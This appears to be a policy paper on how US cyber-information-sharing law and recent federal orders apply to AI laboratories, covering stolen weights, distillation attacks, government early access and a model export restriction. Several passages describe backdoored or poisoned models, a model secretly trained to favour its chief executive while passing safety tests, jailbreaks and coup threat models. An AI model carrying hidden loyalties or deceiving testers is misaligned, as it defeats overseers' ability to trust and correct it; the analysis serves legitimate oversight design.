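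The use limit is least suited to cases where officials work inside a laboratory's systems, because the main risk is then the officials' access, and the Act does not address it. An administrator's password does not become an indicator just because an official needed it to expel an intruder. Once the emergency was over, the use limit would not require the official to give up the password or remove a monitoring program. The definitions in section 650 of the U.S. Code include technical assistance to companies affected by cyber risks, so Congress plainly had such help in mind, but it did not extend the use limit to everything officials see while providing it.

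### Weights, training methods and test results

An indicator may include a description of what an attacker took, so a laboratory may report that somebody stole the weights of a certain model. The weights themselves are not indicators, because they don't describe anything. Training methods are not indicators either, unless a method contains a weakness that an attacker could exploit. For example, if a laboratory discovered that outsiders could slip poisoned documents into its training data, it could report that weakness without explaining the rest of its training process.

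There are some exceptions. If an intruder altered a model so that a secret phrase made it leak customers' files, the altered weights might be necessary to identify the threat, much as a malware sample is. The laboratory would be wise to send only the phrase if that were enough to identify the threat. A small model that a laboratory uses to detect attacks might count as a defensive measure, and so might its weights. It would be hard to argue that a general-purpose model is a defensive measure just because engineers sometimes use it for security work.

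It is harder to tell whether the Act covers test results. Laboratories and governments test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. A test showing that an unreleased model can hack would probably not be an indicator, because a court would be unlikely to treat the model's skill at hacking as a security vulnerability. Read literally, the Act's definition does include that skill, because it could help somebody defeat a security control. But the same reading would make every hacking tool a vulnerability, when the word normally means a weakness in the system under attack.

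If spies stole that model, however, its hacking ability would be part of the potential harm from the theft. The Act could then cover the test result even if it had not before, and the laboratory could report at least a summary of the test so that other companies knew what to expect.

A report of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its rules, may or may not qualify as an indicator, depending on which rule the jailbreak defeats. The Act defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. A rule against revealing a customer's files fits that definition, but a rule against explaining how to make nerve gas does not, because it protects people rather than the computer system. A report of a jailbreak that defeats the nerve-gas rule is therefore probably not an indicator, even though the government may care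 more about that jailbreak than about one that exposes a customer's files.

### An attempt to copy the weights

Suppose alarms alert engineers at an AI laboratory that a storage server is sending data to a rented machine abroad, and they cut the connection. They find that the intruder logged in with a contractor's stolen password, used a previously unknown flaw in file-transfer software to reach an unreleased model, and copied 60 gigabytes of its weights, about 3 percent of the total.

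The laboratory may share the foreign machine's address, the intruder's malware, the software flaw and the pattern of the transfers, which the intruder kept small to avoid notice. It may also describe what the intruder took, but it should normally leave out the contractor's name.

Even this short report could reveal a commercial secret, the size of the model. If 60 gigabytes is 3 percent of the weights, the full set is about 2,000 gigabytes. At two bytes per weight, a common format, that is roughly a trillion weights. Other companies do not need both figures to defend themselves, so the laboratory could leave one out.

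If the laboratory uses the DHS web form, the filtered report should reach all seven appropriate federal entities. They may use it to warn other laboratories, trace the attackers, and prosecute them for computer intrusion or the theft of trade secrets. The NSA could probably also use it to spy on the unit responsible. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's main center for testing AI models, would also receive the report. It could not use it to punish the laboratory for lawful but careless security, or as leverage in negotiations over access to its next model.

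On Saturday the laboratory asks the FBI and the NSA for help because it cannot tell whether the intruder is still inside. Their specialists want a copy of the storage server, a map of the internal network, a list of everybody who can open the weights, and the contractor's messages. In this material they may also find:

- the date of the next training run and the number of chips it will use
- notes explaining why the new model learns faster than its predecessor
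- a test in which the model found serious flaws in power-grid software
- an employee's complaint that managers had rushed a safety review

None of this is necessary to describe the attack, so the use limit and the regulatory bar probably do not cover it. If so, the Act would not stop an official from sending the test result to the Commerce Department, opening an inquiry based on the complaint, or suggesting that a government laboratory try the training method. Trade-secret law, the Constitution or a contract might prevent some of these uses. The information the laboratory would most want to protect is in what it handed over on Saturday, not in Friday's indicators.

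### Distillation attacks

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without entering the laboratory's network. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Laboratories do this with their own models, for instance to make a cheaper version of a large one. In a distillation attack, a rival sends a laboratory's model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

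Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had collected 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That is an average of about 670 per account, few enough that many of the accounts could look like those of ordinary customers. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused actors based mostly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also promised to share information about these campaigns with American AI companies, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

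In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory describing distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. The advisory named DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other companies, according to AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence. The agencies advised American laboratories to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, and to share information with each other.

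It is uncertain whether the Act protects that sharing. According to AFCEA, the Chinese companies hide behind several cloud providers and resellers, which violates the laboratories' terms of service. Under the Act, an action that "solely involves" breaking a consumer agreement is not a threat. The words "solely" and "consumer" narrow this exclusion, which helps the laboratories. A business that connects its software to a model usually does so under commercial terms, not consumer ones, and a campaign that uses false identities or stolen payment cards involves more than a broken agreement. But the exclusion might well cover a rival that bought thousands of ordinary chatbot subscriptions in its own name and did nothing wrong except train on the answers.

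Even if the campaign escapes the exclusion, it must also threaten harm to a system or its information. A laboratory would probably argue that the campaign harms confidentiality, because millions of answers together reveal what it keeps secret in the weights. The rival would answer that the laboratory sells those answers to anyone who pays and that the weights never left the laboratory. The laboratory has a better case if the rival used jailbreaks to extract hidden instructions or other private material, as the White House memo alleged, or if the rival sent questions so fast that other customers could not use the service.

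Whether distillation is a cyber threat matters a good deal for antitrust law. Laboratories can best detect distillation campaigns by comparing suspicious accounts, but the Act's antitrust exemption does not cover exchanges of customer lists or agreements to boycott someone. If distillation is a cyber threat, the details of a fraudulent account are probably an indicator, and each laboratory can use them to decide for itself whom to block. If it is not, rivals who exchange the same details may appear to be agreeing on which customers to refuse. The Act would also give them no immunity if a customer they had wrongly accused sued them for sharing the details. And if a laboratory sent the details to an agency, the Act would not limit how the agency used them.

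Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what companies need for AI, but that the Act would "absolutely" benefit from new definitions related to things like distillation attacks. He is probably right on both points, because a good argument may win a lawsuit, but cautious company lawyers would want definitions clear enough to avoid one.

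Congress has some wording to work from. The House Rules Committee (2025) published a text that would add a definition of artificial intelligence to the Act, though that definition alone would not settle whether distillation is a threat. A later text from the House Rules Committee (2026) lists the copying of weights and systematic querying as separate ways in which AI models may be vulnerable. The distinction is useful because a law about stolen weights could easily miss a rival that only queries the model. Warner's bill mentions "model theft or extraction attacks", but its definitions are for that bill and would not amend the Act's.

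A new definition could also be too broad. Independent researchers send models thousands of questions to look for bias or dangerous behavior, sometimes against the company's wishes. If the definition treated all systematic querying as a cyber threat, a laboratory could report these researchers to seven federal agencies with immunity. Congress could reduce this risk by covering only people who use deception or evade a block to collect answers for training a competing model.

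### Existing channels between laboratories and the government

The federal government already has several ways to exchange security information with AI companies, but the public descriptions of them contain little about how the government may use what it learns.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the task to DHS, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a senior CISA official knew of no completion date and called the work an "ongoing policy dialogue". The center had apparently not opened by early December.

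IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the information-sharing centers that industries already have. IT-ISAC has an interest in this because it runs one of them, but a laboratory's security team may well prefer people it already trusts to a new body. Whether the center was new or existing, the Act's use limit would apply only when it passed indicators or defensive measures to the government. The limit would not protect a confidential discussion of training methods.

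CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership between the agency and companies, already handles AI security incidents. Of the existing channels, it has the clearest connection to the Act. CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) assures companies that the Act's protections support a "trusted environment" for collaboration on AI security. That assurance could mislead a laboratory that has not read the Act's definitions, because the collaborative also offers "proactive services and engagements", through which officials may learn things that do not count as indicators.

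CAISI's testing agreements involve much more sensitive material. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. CAISI tests models before release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the purpose as assessing what models can do and advancing AI security.

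The terms on which CAISI may use the results or share them with other agencies do not appear to be public. The agreements may contain strict limits, but outsiders cannot check. If the agreements lack such limits, the Act would not supply them, because most test results are not cyber threat indicators.

Warner's bill would go further than these voluntary agreements by requiring developers to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Violations would carry a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The bill restricts what outside researchers may publish after using the NSA's test facility, but the section that creates the access duty does not limit the NSA's own use of the weights. The Act's use limit would not restrict that use either, since weights are not normally indicators.

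New arrangements might also bypass CISA. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency has been missing from public discussions of the White House's new AI task force. On November 12, the task force discussed standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, but it adopted no rule. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is a senior technology official at the Defense Department, which Congress barred from running a portal under the Act. The task force is not a portal, but a laboratory that shared indicators through a new Defense Department channel would generally lose its immunity from suit. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) explains that an August 2026 report proposed making AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency, which would give laboratories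 access to more federal services. The designation might also bring some laboratories under the 2022 incident-reporting law, and they could then no longer choose what to tell the government about an attack.

The most serious known exchange so far concerned other people's security. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They also said they would not publish their methods. Their statement mentioned no limit on what the government could do with the findings.

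A flaw in cryptography probably counts as a security vulnerability, since encryption is a security control. If the companies reported the weaknesses under the Act, the NSA may use them to protect American systems but not to read a foreign trade ministry's communications. But the Act's procedures would have required the government to pass the report to all seven agencies, and anyone trying to keep the discovery secret would have wanted to avoid that. The companies may well have used a private arrangement instead, in which case the use limit would not apply.

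## Whether a use limit would hold for AI laboratories

Congress could close many of these gaps with a new statute extending the Act's use limit to everything officials learn while helping an AI laboratory. But officials might still break the rule, or gain control over the laboratory without breaking it.

### The case for copying the Act

Laboratories probably need federal help. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper about a possible government-led AI program, cites RAND's finding that stopping a determined state from stealing model weights may be impossible without government assistance. It adds that officials may seek more control over AI development as they come to see its importance for national security. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that teams from the intelligence agencies test laboratories' defenses, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests partnerships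 that give laboratories access to highly secure computing environments. Both proposals would bring officials close to the weights.

Few authors seem to have proposed a use limit for federal help in defending AI laboratories. Those who worry about government power over AI companies mostly ask for other safeguards, such as logs, judicial review or published standards. But the Act has several advantages as a model.

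Companies accept the Act's use restrictions. Business groups have spent more than a year asking Congress to renew the Act for ten years, which they would be unlikely to do if regulators had been using reports against the companies that sent them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because few companies have sent much through the Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) program, and a company loses little by supporting a program it barely uses.

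The Act also combines limits on the government's use of information with benefits for the company that shares it, such as immunity from lawsuits. A laboratory that gives the FBI a copy of a server may worry both about what officials will do with it and about lawsuits from customers whose messages are on it, and neither protection alone would address both worries.

A closed list of permitted uses, with all other uses banned by default, is clear and suits a technology that changes quickly. An official who later thinks of a new use must find a permitted purpose for it or ask Congress to add one. If Congress instead listed what officials may not do with a laboratory's secrets, it would have to foresee every abuse.

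A statute is also harder to undo than a presidential promise. President Biden's 2023 order on AI lasted until his successor's first day, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. The Act has lapsed twice, but its survival clause kept the limits in force for data that companies had already shared.

Finally, nobody has found serious misuse of shared data in more than a decade. This is the weakest argument, though it is the one most likely to persuade a legislator.

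### Why the record may not carry over

An official who cares only about consequences will obey a rule if *p* × *L* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *L* is the official's loss if caught, and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule. For a malware signature, *G* is close to zero, so almost any official would obey the rule even if nobody checked and the penalty were trivial. The Act's clean record is therefore weak evidence that *p* and *L* are large enough to protect something valuable.

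A frontier model, one of the most advanced available, is very valuable. An agency with a copy of the weights could use it to search foreign software for flaws or sort through intercepted messages, without the laboratory's safeguards or monitoring. The copy would keep working, unlike a malware signature, which loses most of its value once the attackers change their tools. Most officials are more conscientious than the formula assumes, but even a conscientious one may believe that using the model would save lives.

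*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, argues that a small group with exclusive access to superhuman AI could seize power even in an established democracy. The case for stronger enforcement does not depend on such an extreme scenario, because an agency could badly misuse a model just by doing its ordinary work more aggressively than Congress intended.

Misuse would also be hard to detect. If an agency ran a copied model on a classified network, the laboratory would have no record of it. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a developer may know little about how the government uses its model even under contract, because such contracts often require the developer to retain no data. As AI replaces government staff, fewer people would be able to report an unlawful order, and Forethought warns that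 fewer will be in a position to refuse one.

If a law for AI laboratories were modeled on the Act, the main judges of an agency's conduct, including the inspectors general, would work for the executive branch. A President can remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed more than a dozen, including the one at the Defense Department. An inspector general who expected to be dismissed might hesitate to report that the White House had ordered an agency to break the use limit.

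Broadly defined purposes would also weaken a use limit. A model that is good at finding software flaws is a security tool, so an agency could claim a cybersecurity purpose whenever it used the model to scan American systems. It could make nearly the same argument for much of its spying on foreign hackers. A restriction to cybersecurity purposes might therefore allow officials to do most of what they would want to do with a model, even though it limits what they do with a malware signature.

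"Serious economic harm" could also be read broadly. The Act requires a specific threat, so an agency could not rely on a general fear that foreign laboratories will overtake American ones. But if a named foreign company were about to release a cheap model that would ruin several American firms, an official could call that a specific threat of serious economic harm. The official could then propose running an American laboratory's model to prepare a response, and a court might never review that reading of the Act.

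### The June 2026 order on early access

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which tells several agencies to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to new models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after a classified assessment of their ability to attack and defend computers. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations called defining this category the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out.

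The order requires access under the framework to be subject to "appropriate" protections, including requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and use, but it leaves the contents of the use limit to the framework. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The framework was still secret on October 13, when Lawfare published Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented the sharing of models with foreign governments. They also cannot tell whether the rule on use is a closed list like the Act's or just an instruction to be careful.

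A developer could not use the order itself to enforce the rule, because the order creates no right enforceable against the United States. If the NSA used its 30 days to search for flaws in a foreign trade ministry's software, the developer would need a contract or some other law to object. The order also leaves every agency's existing legal authority intact, so cooperating would not protect a developer from an agency that can regulate it on other grounds.

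The order does not authorize a licensing requirement for new models. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without existing statutory authority or a new law. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) questioned whether the government might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or obtain concessions from developers. Officials could do this without misusing any information, as long as they had some power over whether or when a model reached customers.

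### The withdrawal of two models

The Commerce Department used a power of this kind on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order. It sent Anthropic a letter restricting access by any foreign national to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

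The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a license for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Rozenshtein, the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

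The legal basis was uncertain. Rozenshtein considered it plausible, particularly for the weights, but doubted that using a model remotely counts as receiving an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more skeptical. The letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from certain countries but restricted all foreign nationals. A user who types a question also receives only an answer, not the weights or the source code. Legion Legaltech challenged the restrictions in court on June 23. The department lifted them a week later, after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

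The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, according to Rozenshtein. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official accused the company of "recklessness". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen the technique reveal only a few minor flaws, all already known, which other public models could also find.

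Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release. The think tank CEPA wrote that the government had reviewed and cleared the model, but Anthropic's statement describes joint testing and does not mention clearance. Either way, helping the government test the model did not protect the company from another part of the government.

A use limit would probably not have helped either. The trigger seems to have been a demonstration by another company, not something officials learned while protecting Anthropic. If that company had reported the technique under the Act, Anthropic could have tried to rely on the regulatory bar, which protects the lawful activities of any non-federal entity, not just the one that shared the data. But it is unclear whether the technique would count as an indicator, and nothing public suggests the company used the Act.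 Since Fable was on sale, officials could also have tried the technique themselves and acted on what they saw.

The episode shows that officials can have great power over a laboratory without misusing what companies give them for security. On June 26, OpenAI began releasing its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners and said it was doing so at the government's request. The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but a laboratory in its position would have good reason to hesitate before refusing.

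Groups with different politics reached similar conclusions. The progressive Center for American Progress called the result a de facto licensing system, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called it "a licensing system in disguise". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had argued from the start that the supposedly voluntary order created involuntary preapproval.

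The Center for American Progress also describes two hypothetical abuses under the secret framework. The administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or secretly demand changes to a model's political content before allowing its release. The group offers no evidence that either has happened and accepts that the restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate, but it argues that nobody outside could check.

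Some of these critics would let the government intervene. The Center for American Progress would let the President restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government lacks proportionate remedies and so resorts to blunt ones, such as emergency export controls. Even if Congress created better remedies, it would still have to decide whether officials could use them on the basis of what they had learned while protecting a laboratory.

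### When a laboratory's own leaders are the danger

A bar on regulatory use could also protect leaders of AI projects who are themselves a threat. Forethought's coup report warns about these leaders as well as government officials. A leader could secretly train a model to be loyal to him, and the model could pass safety tests and act on that loyalty only after the military had deployed it.

Suppose government specialists come to a laboratory to look for foreign spies. They find none, but discover that the chief executive and two engineers have been training the company's next model to favor his interests and hide that it does so. Under a statute that copied the Act's bar and extended it to everything the specialists saw, a regulator could not use this evidence against the company if the training was lawful. The training might well be lawful, since no general federal law forbids a company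 to build a biased model.

The Act's definitions make the problem worse, because a cybersecurity threat involves an "unauthorized" effort to harm a system or its information. If a junior engineer altered the model without the company's knowledge, officials could treat that as a threat and respond to it. But if the chief executive approved the change, he would say it was authorized. The customers would not have authorized it, so officials could probably use the evidence to keep the model off government systems and warn other buyers, but they would find it harder to use the evidence to stop the training.

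The Act's crime list would still reach some abuses by a laboratory's leaders. The table assumes that Congress copied the list unchanged.

| What the leader does | Could officials use what they saw to prosecute? |
|---|---|
| Uses the model to break into an election office's computers | Yes, for computer intrusion |
| Sells the weights to a foreign government behind the company's back | Yes, for theft of trade secrets |
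| Gives a foreign government a classified warning the laboratory had received | Probably, for espionage |
| Plans an armed seizure of power with the model's help | Yes, if the plan involves a specific threat of death or serious harm |
| Trains the model to favor him and hides this from customers | Probably not |
| Lies to investors about a failed safety test | Usually not |
| Secretly uses an unreleased model to help a political candidate | Usually not |

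In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is entitled to information on a computer does not violate the computer-crime provision by obtaining it for an improper reason. A chief executive with full access to a model therefore does not commit computer intrusion just by using it for a bad purpose. Wire fraud, which might cover some lies to customers or investors, is not on the Act's list, although the June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize it in cases involving AI and hacking.

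An employee could still report the chief executive, and the Act preserves existing whistleblower protections. The FBI could also open a case using evidence from elsewhere. But the specialists may be the only outsiders who ever examine the training system, and a leader who knew of the bar might invite them in so that the government could not use what they found.

For this reason, some people who want more oversight would probably reject a broad use limit. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organization, said voluntary reports from AI companies are not enough. He wants mandatory reporting of incidents, power to investigate serious ones, and more information about how companies use models internally. Congress could meet these demands and still restrict what security specialists do with their access, but regulators would need a separate way to get the evidence.

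### What an adapted statute would need

An adapted statute would have to restrict officials' access as well as their use of data. It could cover anything that officials receive, observe or gain access to because they are helping to protect a laboratory. That would include passwords, monitoring programs and notes from conversations. Each grant of access would have an end date, after which officials would have to give up their passwords, remove their software and certify that they had done so. The statute should also override any general clause that preserves intelligence activities, like the one in section 1507.

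A use limit for AI laboratories would cover most of what the Act leaves out when investigators examine a laboratory's servers, but the investigators would still remember what they had seen. An NSA engineer who learned why a new model trains faster than its predecessor would take that knowledge to her next job. Congress could bar her from working on the government's own models for two years, but then fewer experts might volunteer to help laboratories.

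The Act mostly restricts the purposes for which information may be used, and an official can nearly always describe a purpose broadly enough to fit. A ban on copying a model's weights, or running the model, without the laboratory's written consent would be easier to apply because an auditor would not need to know why someone had made a copy. The ban should also cover distillation, because an agency could otherwise get much of the benefit without copying the weights. It would need narrow exceptions, for example to let investigators examine a model that an intruder had altered.

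Safety tests would be harder to accommodate, because testing a model requires running it. A laboratory could consent to particular tests on its own machines, with every question and answer recorded. But a test of whether a model can find unknown software flaws may produce a list of them. The statute would have to treat that list as restricted material too, and specify who tells the software's makers.

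The ban would protect a laboratory less if it moved its weights into a government-run computing center, because officials could switch off the machines even if the laboratory kept the encryption keys. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes how a government could gain something close to control by monopolizing the necessary computing resources, without formal nationalization. A laboratory would therefore be safer if it kept its weights in its own data center and the government helped secure that center.

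The U.S. Code requires only "audit capabilities", but a new statute could require a tamper-evident log of every time an official opened a file, ran a model or moved data. Each entry in such a log includes a short code computed from the entry before it. If somebody changes an old entry, the codes no longer match. A determined insider could recompute all the later codes, so the system must regularly send the newest one to somebody outside the agency, such as the laboratory or a court.

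Such a log would make it much easier to produce the missing count of investigations, and it would make secret copying riskier. Forethought proposes comprehensive logs of the government's use of AI, with software that flags suspicious behavior for a court or a congressional committee. But a log records only the events that the system detects. An official could photograph a screen without creating an entry, and an agency that obtained the weights by hacking the laboratory would not log it.

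Someone outside the executive branch would have to read the logs. Congress could give GAO that job, since GAO works for Congress and the President cannot dismiss its head. Forethought also wants GAO to have more capacity to audit AI in national security work. But GAO can only report what it finds, so a court would need power to suspend an agency's access and order it to delete copies. The judges would need technical advisers with security clearances and would depend on the agency for many of the facts. Congressional committees might also show little interest in GAO's reports if the President's party controlled Congress.

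Review could also reduce the danger from other government powers. Criminal law offers a model. When prosecutors force a witness to testify by promising not to use the testimony, and later charge that witness, *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) requires them to prove that their evidence came from a wholly independent source. Congress could put the same burden on any agency that acts against a laboratory within, for example, a year of helping it. The laboratory would then no longer have to prove what prompted the action.

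In June 2026, the Commerce Department could probably have met that burden, because another company had reportedly shown the government the technique. The rule would stop officials from using their help to build a regulatory case against a laboratory, but the laboratory could still face export controls, the loss of federal contracts, and quiet requests from people who could impose either. Congress can fix that only by limiting the government's powers to impose export controls and withdraw contracts.

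A version of the Act adapted for AI laboratories should make it a crime to misuse a laboratory's information inside an agency as well as to disclose it. That would deter an analyst who wanted to copy a model for himself. It would do much less to deter an official acting on orders, because the Justice Department decides whom to prosecute and the President can pardon federal offenders.

A laboratory should therefore be able to sue. The $1,000 minimum damages in the old House bills would be trivial to a company whose model weights might be worth billions of dollars. A court order to stop using the model would probably be worth more to the laboratory than money, although no court can be sure that an agency has deleted every copy. If Congress did provide damages, it should make the agency pay them from its own budget rather than from the general Treasury fund that normally covers judgments against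 the government. The time limit for suing should begin when the laboratory discovers the misuse. The judge would also need a way to examine classified evidence without having to dismiss the case.

The limits would also have to survive the statute's expiry. A survival clause like the Act's would not be enough, because officials could keep collecting information through a password or monitoring program after the law ended. An adapted statute should end officials' access on the expiry date unless the laboratory renews it. The ban on using copies, the logging requirement and the duty to audit should stay in force for as long as the government holds anything obtained from the laboratory. If spies were inside the network on the expiry date, the laboratory would have to choose between losing the officials' help and letting the officials stay under weaker rules. A short automatic extension for emergencies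 would help. A later Congress could still repeal all of these provisions.

A use limit would need an exception giving officials a lawful way to report evidence that a laboratory's leaders were misusing its systems. The exception could cover a short list of acts, such as hiding a model's loyalties from its buyers, deceiving safety testers, or using a model to take power unlawfully. Congress would first have to define some of these acts and make them illegal. Officials would take specific facts to a judge, who could order the laboratory to preserve records or pause a training run, but could not give the agency control of the model.

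This would let specialists act on the chief executive's secret training without giving regulators access to everything else they had seen. But it would also give a hostile administration an incentive to accuse a laboratory of insider abuse whenever it wanted more access. The evidence might also be hard to judge. *AI Integrity* recommends a new federal research program on detecting subverted models, which suggests that current methods are not very reliable. A judge might have only hours to decide whether a hidden instruction was sabotage or a legitimate experiment, and the main expert witness might work for the agency that wanted the model.
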